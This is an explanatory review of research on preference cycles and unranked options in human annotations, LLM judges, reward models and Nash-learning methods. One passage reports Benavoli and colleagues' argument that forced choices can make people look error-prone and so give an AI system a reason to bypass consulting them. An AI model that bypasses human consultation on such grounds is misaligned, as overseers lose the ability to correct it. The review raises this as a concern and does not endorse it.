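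In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older judges on chatbots' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval. They chose sets of three chatbots whose answers were clearly different in quality, similar in quality, or a mix of both.

| Judge | Source | Cycle rate | Rate for a judge that flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% | 50% |
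| Llama-4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |

The last column differs because the two papers seem to count cases differently. Random choices on three pairs have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge choosing at random would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. Jahan and colleagues appear to leave out cases where the first two choices already rule out a cycle, for example because B beat both A and C. In the remaining cases, a random last choice would complete a cycle half the time. The two papers' rates therefore aren't directly comparable, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than random choice.

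The main reason seems to be position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the answer on the left will produce a cycle if A appears left of B, B left of C, and C left of A. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Even so, swapping the order reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96 per cent of instructions.

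Position bias doesn't explain all the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo still produced some when its preferences were the same in both orders. The rate of these cycles was between 4 and 6 per cent when the best and worst chatbots were far apart in quality, and 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo uses different criteria for different pairs, as the buyer did with the boxes of Christmas ornaments. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased violations of transitivity, and allowing ties increased both. Ties may increase violations partly because they allow new kinds of inconsistency, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C.

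These cycles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, and they found none among the 20 chatbots' overall win rates. Combining many judgements can therefore hide a cycle, although combining Ann, Ben and Carla's consistent rankings created one.

More capable models seem to produce fewer cycles. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them pick one and do it. On questions based on Quora, the correlation between a model's capability and its probability of choosing in a cycle was −0.67. After the researchers excluded models with strong position bias, the correlation among the remaining 14 was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the GDPval set of professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily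 be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues still consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a model that chooses in cycles is incoherent whatever the reason. That reasoning is fair for judging how far to rely on a model, but less helpful for deciding whether cycles reveal anything about values, since favouring the first option on a list isn't a value.

### Several rankings inside one model

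A model that gives different answers to the same question could be using several consistent rankings, as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven models with public weights in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked the models to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit, varying the wording, order and labels of the options.

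The researchers first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, a single set of scores with the same kind of random noise on every option implies that it will choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far more than chance would allow in nearly all cases, including when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. A model can break the rule without a cycle, for example by choosing A over C only 75 per cent of the time. But one model, GPT-OSS 20B, produced a clear cycle in the car dilemmas. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

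Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own set of scores. In the mixture, each choice depends on one set of scores picked at random or, with some probability, on a coin flip. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did. The biggest gains were on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

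The sets of scores don't necessarily represent competing moral outlooks. They can be read that way in the human data on the car dilemmas, where the largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, favoured protecting doctors and executives. But several models also needed more than one ranking for the factual questions, which have a correct complete ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third among 50 in two of its components and forty-first in the dominant one. A cycle in a model's judgements can therefore come from confusion about facts, and a mixture's success in predicting the cycle doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers also acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could look like several rankings.

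### Treating cycles as label errors

Cleaning a training set can remove cycles unintentionally, because a label that helps form a cycle can look like a mistake. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how they cleaned 40 million comparisons from public datasets with the help of people, language models and reward models. They trained one of the reward models, the "gold" model, only on labels that people had verified. In the automatic stage of cleaning, one filter kept a comparison only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a group of language-model judges or their best reward model so far.

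Suppose the labels put A over B, B over C and C over A, and the gold model scores A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The label for C over A contradicts the scores, so it fails the filter, and the remaining labels no longer form a cycle. If the gold model had scored C highest and B lowest, the label for B over C would have failed instead. A model that gives each answer a single score must contradict at least one label in every cycle, so at least one label will look like an error even if nobody made a mistake.

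The developers also tried reversing the labels of comparisons they had discarded. In the first example, that would leave the consistent ranking A, B, C. Adding the reversed comparisons to the training data raised their 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

This is good evidence that many of the discarded labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. It doesn't show that cyclic labels in particular were errors. If Ann, Ben and Carla had supplied the labels, reversing one would overrule two of them on that pair, even though nobody had made a mistake. The developers say they did not rigorously check the reversed labels, and that for some subjective preferences it is often infeasible to determine which response is better. Correcting cycles seems sensible for mathematics and factual questions, where a true ranking exists. For advice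 about careers or family, it would be better to ask the same annotators again before changing anything. The other option is to keep the cycle and train a model that can represent it, which requires something other than one score per answer.

### Cycles and unranked options

A cycle of strict preferences violates transitivity, while unranked options violate completeness, and either can occur without the other. So finding a cycle doesn't show that any options are unranked, and a person may be unable to rank some options even if their preferences contain no cycles.

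Forced choices blur this distinction. In Chang's dessert example, the sorbet is unranked against both the plain pie and the creamy one. Suppose that the person always chooses the creamy pie over the plain one, but has to name a winner when comparing either pie with the sorbet, and does so by flipping a coin. There is a one in four chance of choosing both the plain pie over the sorbet and the sorbet over the creamy pie. With the genuine preference for cream, those choices complete a cycle:

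- creamy pie over plain pie, which is a real preference
- plain pie over sorbet, which is a coin flip
- sorbet over creamy pie, which is a coin flip

If three options are all unranked against one another, the chance of a cycle is also one in four. This person never claimed that the plain pie was better than the sorbet, but a developer who sees only the labels could wrongly conclude that the person has irrational preferences or that one of the labels is a mistake.

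Unranked options don't always lead to cycles. Someone who settles every hard comparison by taking the cheaper dessert will choose consistently if the prices all differ. If they instead use price for one pair and appearance for another, they may produce the same cycle every time. That repeated cycle looks more like a genuine cyclic preference than choices made by coin flip would.

Asking the same questions many times might not reveal the coin flips either. In the dessert example, the person chooses the creamy pie over the plain one every time, the plain pie over the sorbet half the time, and the sorbet over the creamy pie half the time. These proportions add up to exactly 2, so they pass Regenwetter and colleagues' test. A person who always ranked the creamy pie above the plain one, and ranked the sorbet above both pies half the time and below both the other half, would produce the same proportions.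 Someone's choices can therefore fit a mixture of complete rankings even if that person never had a complete ranking.

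## Can choices reveal that two options are unranked rather than equal?

If a person's preferences are transitive, their choices can reveal that they don't treat two options as equal, provided they also compare both with a suitable third option. Showing that the two are unranked is harder, because someone who is merely unsure which is better may choose the same way.

Choices between only two options reveal very little. As with annotators' votes, an even split in one person's choices may mean equality, no ranking, ignorance or carelessness. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if we assume complete preferences, picking one option shows that the person finds it at least as good as the other. Without that assumption, the choice may show only that they had to pick something.

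### A third option as a test

Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer can tell indifference from indecision by looking at a person's other choices. If someone finds a sorbet and a plain pie equally good, any dessert they like more than the pie should also be one they like more than the sorbet, and the same goes for desserts they like less. Chang's sorbet and pie fail this test because adding cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet. The person is therefore indecisive between them by Eliaz and Ok's criterion.

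*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) applies this criterion to repeated choices. It counts one option as preferred to another only if the person picks it every time. One of its examples has the same structure as the desserts. In dessert terms, the person always picks the creamy pie over the plain one, but picks the sorbet half the time against either. If this person had a complete ranking and chose at random only between equally good options, the sorbet would be as good as each pie, so the pies would be equally good, which contradicts always picking the creamy one. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it much more reasonable to conclude that the person is undecided between the sorbet and the pies.

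Requiring the same choice every time makes the test fragile. Someone who picks the creamy pie 99 times in 100 counts as having no preference, although Ok and Tserenjigmid admit that the exception is more plausibly a mistake or a change of mood. If a person slips at least once on every pair, the test can't distinguish them from someone who finds all the desserts equally good.

A second test in the same paper checks whether the choices could come from someone who has a complete ranking and occasionally picks a worse option, but never more often than a better one. For such a person, an even split between two options means that they are equally good. Now suppose that someone picks the creamy pie over the plain one nine times in ten, splits evenly between the sorbet and each pie, and picks the creamy pie more often than the plain one when all three are on offer. The even splits put the sorbet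 level with both pies, but the other choices put the creamy pie above the plain one, so no complete ranking fits. The proportions are the same as in the earlier example of the blunt and warm answers, but here they come from one person.

Even a perfectly clean pattern of choices wouldn't settle whether completeness has failed, because other explanations remain. Ok and Tserenjigmid don't study changing tastes or lapses of attention, and as we saw with cycles, a person whose complete ranking varies from day to day can produce similar proportions. Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone who takes completeness for granted can run the small-improvement argument in reverse and conclude that transitivity fails. On this view, the sorbet is exactly as good as each pie, but "equally good" doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, as with the thousand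 cups of coffee. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better".

### Small improvements offered to ordinary people

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tried the small-improvement test on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. They then compared the artist's career with the legal career plus two extra days of holiday, and finally the legal career with and without the extra days. Another 97 people answered the same questions about careers at two equally appealing law firms.

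Among people who at first found neither law firm better, 78 chose the firm that then offered more holiday, and only nine still found neither better. When the choice was between careers as a lawyer and an artist, 42 people at first found neither better, and 33 of them still found neither better after the legal career gained two days of holiday. But only 20 of those 33 said that the legal career with the extra holiday was better than the one without. The other 13 apparently didn't count two days as an improvement, so their answers can't show that the careers were unequal.

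Twenty of the 99 people therefore showed the full pattern, compared with one of the 97 who considered the law firms. In a second study, people chose between going out with friends and doing sport, with a dollar added to one option. About 16 per cent showed the full pattern, compared with about 4 per cent of people choosing between two fitness clubs.

Most participants did not show the pattern, but it was much more common when the options differed in kind. Messerli and Reuter argue that uncertainty is a poor explanation, because most people know what an evening with friends is like, and someone only slightly unsure of their preferences should have been able to choose once the dollar was added. The second reason is weak, because a person may be unsure by much more than a dollar. The comparison groups don't rule out uncertainty either, since people have much less to be unsure about when choosing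 between two similar law firms. A better control would use options that differ in kind but that people firmly consider equal, though such pairs may be hard to find.

In a third study, 71 people who found neither a legal career nor an architect's career better said how much extra holiday would make them choose one over the other. The average was about nine days. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose based on the holiday alone, so those who valued holidays more would ask for fewer days. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) and concluded that the careers were on a par or roughly equal. But people who value holidays more should need fewer days on those views too, because each day makes the career more attractive to them, so the result doesn't clearly favour either side.

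Their follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli, 2017), found a practical problem with the test. People named two drinks, events or courses of study, neither of which they could call better than the other. The researchers then offered a 5 per cent discount on one. Among those who still had no preference, only 6 of 21 in the drinks group, 3 of 14 in the events group and 17 of 29 in the courses group said that the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. When 103 other people answered only that last question, between 85 and 91 per cent said the discounted option was better. Many people in the first study seem to have dismissed an obvious improvement because they had just answered "neither" twice, so researchers should ask the three questions separately.

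### Paying to postpone or to flip a coin

Economists have also studied what people do when they don't have to choose. Someone who finds two options equally good loses nothing by picking either, so they have no reason to pay to postpone the choice or have a coin decide it, but someone who can't rank the options might. Ok and Tserenjigmid cite experiments by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and others as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. They add that Agranov and Ortoleva (2020) suggest people may randomise because they can't clearly compare the options.

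Both kinds of behaviour have other explanations. A person may postpone a choice in the hope of learning more, or want a coin flip because they like leaving things to chance. Reuter and Messerli asked people whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to choose. Among those still undecided between two courses after the discount, 15 of 29 said yes, compared with 14 of 25 of those whom the discount had swayed. There was no significant difference for drinks or events either. The stakes mattered more. Of 83 people choosing where to spend one year abroad, 62 accepted a coin flip, compared with only 39 of 78 choosing where to spend 25 years. The questions were hypothetical, but the results suggest that accepting a coin flip is a poor sign of whether options are equal or unranked.

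A more informative design gives people separate ways to express a tie and to avoid choosing. In the laboratory experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants could select several options from each menu. Some had to select at least one, while others could also avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. The analysis compared each person's choices with three models, some of which allowed incomplete preferences.

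Models with incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22 per cent of all participants, and those choices typically distinguished indifference from indecision. This is the most direct evidence here that choices can separate the two. But about 40 per cent of participants fit none of the models well, and it's unclear how far the results extend to long answers on moral or personal questions.

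### Why forced choices look like noise

In ordinary annotation, people have no such freedom. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a rational person with two conflicting utilities can look like someone with one utility who makes random errors.

Suppose an annotator judges a blunt answer and a warm one by usefulness and comfort. If the blunt answer is both more useful and more comforting, it is better. If one answer is more useful and the other more comforting, Benavoli and colleagues treat the two as incomparable.

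When forced to choose, the annotator puts a weight w on usefulness and 1 − w on comfort, and picks the blunt answer if

wa + (1 − w)b > 0

The annotator has no fixed weight in mind, so w varies a little from one occasion to the next. Call its average t and its standard deviation τ, and write w as t + e, where e is the deviation on a particular occasion. The left-hand side becomes

[ta + (1 − t)b] + e(a − b)

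The part in square brackets is the same every time. It is the difference between the two answers on a single utility that combines usefulness and comfort with weight t. The other part is random, with a standard deviation of τ|a − b|. If e roughly follows a bell curve, the probability of picking the blunt answer is

P(blunt over warm) ≈ Φ([ta + (1 − t)b] / (τ|a − b|))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For a person with a single utility and ordinary random errors, the formula is the same except that the denominator is a constant. Here the denominator grows with the difference between a and b, which is largest when usefulness and comfort strongly favour opposite answers.

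The table shows three pairs of answers with the same average advantage, when t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1.

| Advantage in usefulness (a) | Advantage in comfort (b) | Average advantage | Size of noise | Chance of picking the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 76% |

A reward model that assumes constant noise would infer a smaller advantage from the 76 per cent. Benavoli and colleagues are more worried about a system that must decide whether to consult a person before acting. In their model, consulting the person is never the best option for a system that is certain of the person's utility and attributes their inconsistency to mistakes. Forcing a rational person to choose between incomparable options can make them look error-prone and so give the system a reason to bypass them. If the person can report that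 the options are incomparable, they no longer look error-prone, and consulting them is never worse than the alternatives. The argument depends on the system's unwarranted certainty as well as on the forced choices.

### Can the noise serve as a signal?

The formula suggests a way to find pairs that involve a conflict. Suppose the misspelt blunt answer is 4 points more useful than the warm one and 4 points less comforting, so the annotator picks each half the time. Correcting the spelling adds 0.2 points to both usefulness and comfort. The annotator will always pick the corrected blunt answer over the misspelt one, but will pick it over the warm answer only about 60 per cent of the time. With a single utility and constant noise, the two percentages would be the same, because the warm answer and the misspelt one would have the same utility.

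This could also distinguish a conflict between values from a failure to notice small differences. Someone who misses small differences should choose inconsistently between any two answers of similar value, including two blunt ones, whereas someone torn between usefulness and comfort should do so mainly when one answer is more useful and the other more comforting.

However, the same formula describes someone who has a complete ranking. Suppose the correct weight on usefulness is exactly t, and the annotator misjudges it slightly each time. Their choices would be identical to those of a person with no correct weight. A developer can use the noise to find where people struggle to weigh one consideration against another, but not to determine whether there is a right way to weigh them. Measuring the noise also requires many answers. If the true rate is 50 per cent, even 20 independent answers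 from one person leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

### Can annotators recognise unranked options?

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish unranked options from equality or uncertainty. For example, the same choice of Lisbon over Barcelona could come from a traveller who preferred Lisbon all along, one who found the cities unranked and picked arbitrarily, or one who started without a preference and formed one by deliberating.

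Wang accepts that letting annotators label a pair "incommensurable", Wang's word for unranked, could solve the problem in principle, but doubts that it would in practice. Few people know the concept, and telling it apart from indifference or uncertainty takes careful philosophical work. Training a large and varied group of annotators to do this would be hard, while relying on a few experts would make the labels unrepresentative and less democratic. If Wang is right, annotators may mean different things by the "incomparable" label that algorithms such as Drago and colleagues' learn from.

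Wang is right about a single choice and probably right about the label. But annotators don't need to know the concept for a small-improvement test, which Wang also uses to explain what unranked options are. Messerli and Reuter's participants only had to say whether one option was better, worse or neither, and a researcher could look for the pattern afterwards. Wang's objection is stronger when applied to what we conclude from that pattern. The pattern gives us reason to reject equality, but people who are unsure of their own preferences could produce it too.

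### An annotation protocol

A developer could combine these methods on a sample of pairs:

1. For each pair of answers A and B, write slightly better versions, A+ and B+, for example by correcting a spelling mistake. Ask separate annotators to confirm that each is an improvement. Include some control pairs that should be equal, such as two correct colours of the rainbow.
2. Have each annotator compare A with B, A+ with B, B+ with A, A+ with A, and B+ with B. Spread these over several sessions among unrelated pairs, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Repeat each comparison three times on different days, swapping the sides.
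3. Let annotators choose a winner, call the answers equally good, or opt out. Anyone who opts out gives a reason in plain words: "I need more information", "each is better in a way I can't weigh against the other", or "I haven't looked closely enough".
4. After a tie or an opt-out, ask which answer the annotator would pick if they had to. This provides an ordinary label and shows how stable their forced choices are.
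5. If an annotator needs more information, supply it and ask again. If small improvements make no difference, try larger ones.

Improving both answers guards against a hidden preference. If B were slightly better than A, improving A might not be enough to make it win, but improving B would make the preference for B easier to detect.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
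| The same answer wins every time | A stable preference | The annotator may be repeating a remembered choice |
| A and B tie, but A+ beats B and B+ beats A | A and B are equal, or nearly so | A difference smaller than the improvement |
| No winner between A and B, A+ and B, or B+ and A, but A+ beats A and B+ beats B | A and B are not equal if preferences are transitive | Unranked options, vagueness or uncertainty |
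| The same pattern, but no preference for A+ over A or B+ over B | The annotator doesn't value the improvements | Whether A and B are equal or unranked |
| More information produces a stable winner | Ignorance caused the opt-out | Whether the annotator would have decided anyway, given time |
| Forced choices vary between A and B, but A+ always beats A and B+ always beats B | Difficulty weighing different considerations | Whether there is a correct way to weigh them |
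| Forced choices vary on every pair, including the controls with obvious improvements | Carelessness or confusion | Everything about the annotator's values |
| No winner despite more information and larger improvements, with "can't weigh" as the repeated reason | The strongest evidence for unranked options | A hidden ranking or a vague boundary |

Each annotator would make 15 judgements per pair before any follow-up questions, so 500 pairs with five annotators per pair would take 37,500 judgements. Testing a whole training set this way is too expensive, but a developer could start with advice on personal and moral matters, where unranked options seem most likely. The developer should also keep each annotator's results separate, because the combined results of people with complete but opposite rankings can match the third outcome in the table.

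## Do models that predict comparisons without a score solve the problem?

Models that compare two answers directly can represent preference cycles, which a single score per answer can't. But they have no output for marking two answers as unranked. Such a model takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first. It can assign a probability of 0.7 to each of A over B, B over C and C over A, because its predictions don't have to come from one set of scores.

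A comparison model can also match the votes on the blunt and warm answers exactly, including the even splits that the best-fitting scores turned into 64 per cent. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), its predictions depend little on how often each pair appears in the data, because the right prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer one answer over the other. With limited data, the mix of pairs can still affect the result.

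The simplest way to build a comparison model is to show a language model both answers and train it to output "1" or "2". However, the order of the answers can change the prediction, and the number of pairs grows quickly. A hundred answers to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, and the model has to process each one.

### Vectors instead of scores

The General Preference Model avoids reading every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, have a network read each answer once and output a vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers and can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. If the vectors for A and B are (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the preference score is

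s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the score but not its size, a property called skew-symmetry. Comparing an answer with itself therefore gives zero. The logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model turns the score into a probability.

The network rescales every vector to length one, so the score equals the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A's vector to B's. An answer therefore beats any other whose vector is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. For example, three vectors 120 degrees apart could be A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87).

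| Comparison | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| B over C | (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| C over A | (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Each answer beats the next, and the last beats the first. For stronger preferences, the model multiplies the scores by a weight that depends on the prompt. A weight of about 2.5 would raise the probabilities to 0.9.

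The full model uses longer vectors, treats each pair of numbers as a separate plane, and adds up the scores from all the planes. Two planes are enough for the blunt and warm answers. If both blunt answers lie in the first plane and the warm one lies in the second, the warm answer scores zero against each blunt answer, while the blunt answers can still have a nonzero score against each other. Comparing a hundred answers requires running the network a hundred times, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

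Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles that they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100 per cent of the comparisons correctly on all four sets of cycles, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50 and 63 per cent. They tested both models on the training dataset, but used different pairs from those in training. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model couldn't have done much better. The test confirms that the vectors can store a cycle, but it didn't measure how often real preferences form one.

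On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best vector models scored 82.3 and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9 when both started from a small language model. With a larger one, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. These gains probably have little to do with cycles, because most RewardBench items compare only two answers and a cycle needs at least three.

Zhang and colleagues also used each type of model to train a chatbot, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with a reference model's. After three rounds of training, the chatbot trained with the vector model had the higher win rate in all four comparisons, but the lower one in all four after a correction for length. The answers had grown longer, in one case from an average of 1,969 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,249. Much of the apparent improvement may reflect GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers.

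### Putting a ranking back in

Vectors can easily represent a cycle, but they can have trouble also representing an answer that beats everything in it. In a single plane, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no other answer can beat them all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra planes help with some cycles, but that for any fixed number of planes there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by one answer.

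Their solution is to give each answer both a score and a vector:

s(A over B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic score

The first part is an ordinary ranking, and the second comes from the General Preference Model. The design relies on a theorem that any skew-symmetric set of preference scores splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part whose scores average zero for each answer. Suppose the preference scores are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A. Averaging each answer's scores, including a zero against itself, gives ⅔ for A and −⅓ each for B and C.

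| Comparison | Total | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the last row, people split evenly between C and A because the ranking favours A exactly as much as the cycle favours C.

Huang and colleagues also tested their method on constructed data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Their method found the dominant answer faster than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which didn't involve constructed cycles, it averaged 57.6 with a small starting model, against 56.4 for the best alternative, and 71.0 with a larger one, against 70.1. The General Preference Model's advantage over Bradley–Terry almost disappeared on this test, and with the larger starting model it scored no higher.

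Huang and colleagues cite results on the Ties set as evidence that their method handles preferences that aren't strict. The correct answers in that set are equally good rather than unranked. With each starting model, the method beat the best alternative by 0.98 percentage points, or one prompt out of 102.

According to the theorem, the cyclic vectors should average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the ranking. Its size is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

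### Training towards an equilibrium

Without a score for each answer, reinforcement learning needs another target. In Munos and colleagues' method, Nash learning from human feedback, two players answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer their answer to the other player's. The language model learns a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. When both players use such a strategy, neither can gain by changing it, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

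In the 70 per cent cycle above, a player who always submits A loses 70 per cent of the time to an opponent who submits C. If the player instead submits each answer a third of the time, no opponent can expect to win more than half the time, because any answer wins 70 per cent of the time against one of the three, 30 per cent against another and 50 per cent against itself. The trained model therefore gives all three answers equally often.

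The equilibrium proportions don't measure how much support each answer has, so they are harder to interpret when the cycle is uneven. If people prefer A to B by 90 per cent, B to C by 60 and C to A by 60, the equilibrium gives A and B one-sixth of the time each and C two-thirds. A has the best average record, but C benefits from beating A.

Munos and colleagues show the appeal of a mixture of answers using an example with three types of people and three answers. Each type always prefers one answer to another, but splits evenly when comparing either with the third. If the types make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, training against a reward model, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, produces one answer every time, and a tiny change in the population can switch it to another. The equilibrium gives the three answers 34, 34 and 32 per cent of the time, and the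 same change shifts these shares only slightly.

Each type in this example chooses like someone who always prefers the creamy pie to the plain one but flips a coin between the sorbet and either pie. The example could therefore describe people with unranked options, although Munos and colleagues don't discuss this. Combining the types' choices produces a majority cycle, which causes the model to mix the answers.

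Nash learning also does well with the blunt and warm answers. Suppose all three answers start out equally likely, and the penalty is about as strong as in the earlier example with β at 0.1. Because payoffs are now probabilities, the equivalent number is about 0.025. The trained model gives the correct blunt answer and the warm one almost exactly half the time each, and almost never gives the misspelt one. Training with a reward model produced the blunt answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

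This depends on the split being nearly even. If 52 per cent of people prefer a blunt answer to a warm one and those are the only options, training more than doubles the odds of the blunt answer, just as it does with a correctly fitted reward model. With no penalty, the trained model always gives the blunt answer. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, when there are no exact ties and no penalty, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by a majority, however narrow. So under Nash learning, a slight lean among annotators can still become the same advice for everyone who asks whether to move home to care for a parent.

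Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that preparing for the worst possible opponent is needlessly pessimistic. Their method starts with one answer, draws another that people tend to prefer, and repeats. They show that when preferences are close to transitive, the first round of either method gives almost the same result as a reward model, and the cyclic part of the preferences starts to affect the result in the second round.

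Practical versions can also reintroduce scores. Direct Nash optimisation is meant to work with general preferences, but in its practical form a language model rates each answer separately, and the ratings replace win rates. Those ratings rank all the answers to a prompt, so they can't preserve a cycle among them. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reproduced the method and raised a small Llama model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent. They note that the practical version doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees, and GPT-4o both rated the training answers and judged the results. A developer can instead compare answers in pairs when the model responds. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples several answers, predicts the comparison for every pair and computes the equilibrium among them.

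### Why one half is still ambiguous

These models give up transitivity but keep completeness. They all assume that

P(A over B) + P(B over A) = 1

so no probability is left for "neither". If the prediction is above one half, the model favours A, if it is below, the model favours B, and if it is exactly one half, the model treats them as level. That is the wrong repair for someone who finds the sorbet and the pies unranked, because their preferences are transitive and only completeness fails. It may still be the right repair for majority votes, which do form cycles in some datasets.

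A prediction of an even split is as ambiguous as an evenly split vote. The vectors add to the ambiguity, because two answers can score zero against each other when their vectors are identical, opposite or in different planes. Answers with identical vectors get the same result against every other answer, as equally good answers should, but answers with opposite vectors get reversed results, so whatever beats one loses to the other.

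A developer could use this to run the small-improvement test on the model's predictions. If the model predicts that the warm answer is level with both blunt ones, but that one blunt answer clearly beats the other, the warm answer isn't simply equal to both. Scores can't represent this pattern. But as with votes, the developer would need predictions for individual annotators, and even then couldn't rule out uncertainty. To report directly that two answers are unranked, the model would need another possible output, such as the fourth label that Drago and colleagues use.

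### Can graders answer "neither"?

Language models used as graders can already produce such an output, since they write their verdicts in words. A grader typically reads two answers, explains its reasoning and names a winner. Developers often convert the verdict into a number, for example by using the probability of the word that names the winner, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. But they could also allow the verdicts "equal" and "can't be ranked".

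Graders seldom declare a tie when they are allowed to. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) let GPT-5 answer "A", "B" or "TIE" on 7,000 pairs, and it chose a tie for only 3.9 per cent. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately out of 100, 59.8 per cent of pairs tied, largely because it used only about 20 different scores. Where these scores tied but the reference ratings differed, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9 per cent of the time when comparing the answers directly, and was right in 78.5 per cent of cases.

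Training can make graders better at recognising ties. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that a grader trained with 6,000 tied examples recognised 98.8 per cent of ties, compared with 51.2 per cent for another type of reward model. During reinforcement learning, however, a tie counted as a win, because an answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader judged it at least as good as a reference answer and 0 if it was worse.

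The most relevant evidence comes from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which gave graders separate labels for "equal" and "underdetermined". The graders compared pairs of answers on five criteria, such as correctness and brevity. They were told to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on some criterion, they had to answer "underdetermined". One version of the test made this easy by telling graders which answer won on each criterion.

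Six models that answered without step-by-step reasoning got every clear winner and every equal pair right. But on 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of cases. When a model chose the same answer in either order, that answer was always the one that won on more criteria, although the instructions forbade counting. Models that reasoned first broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements.

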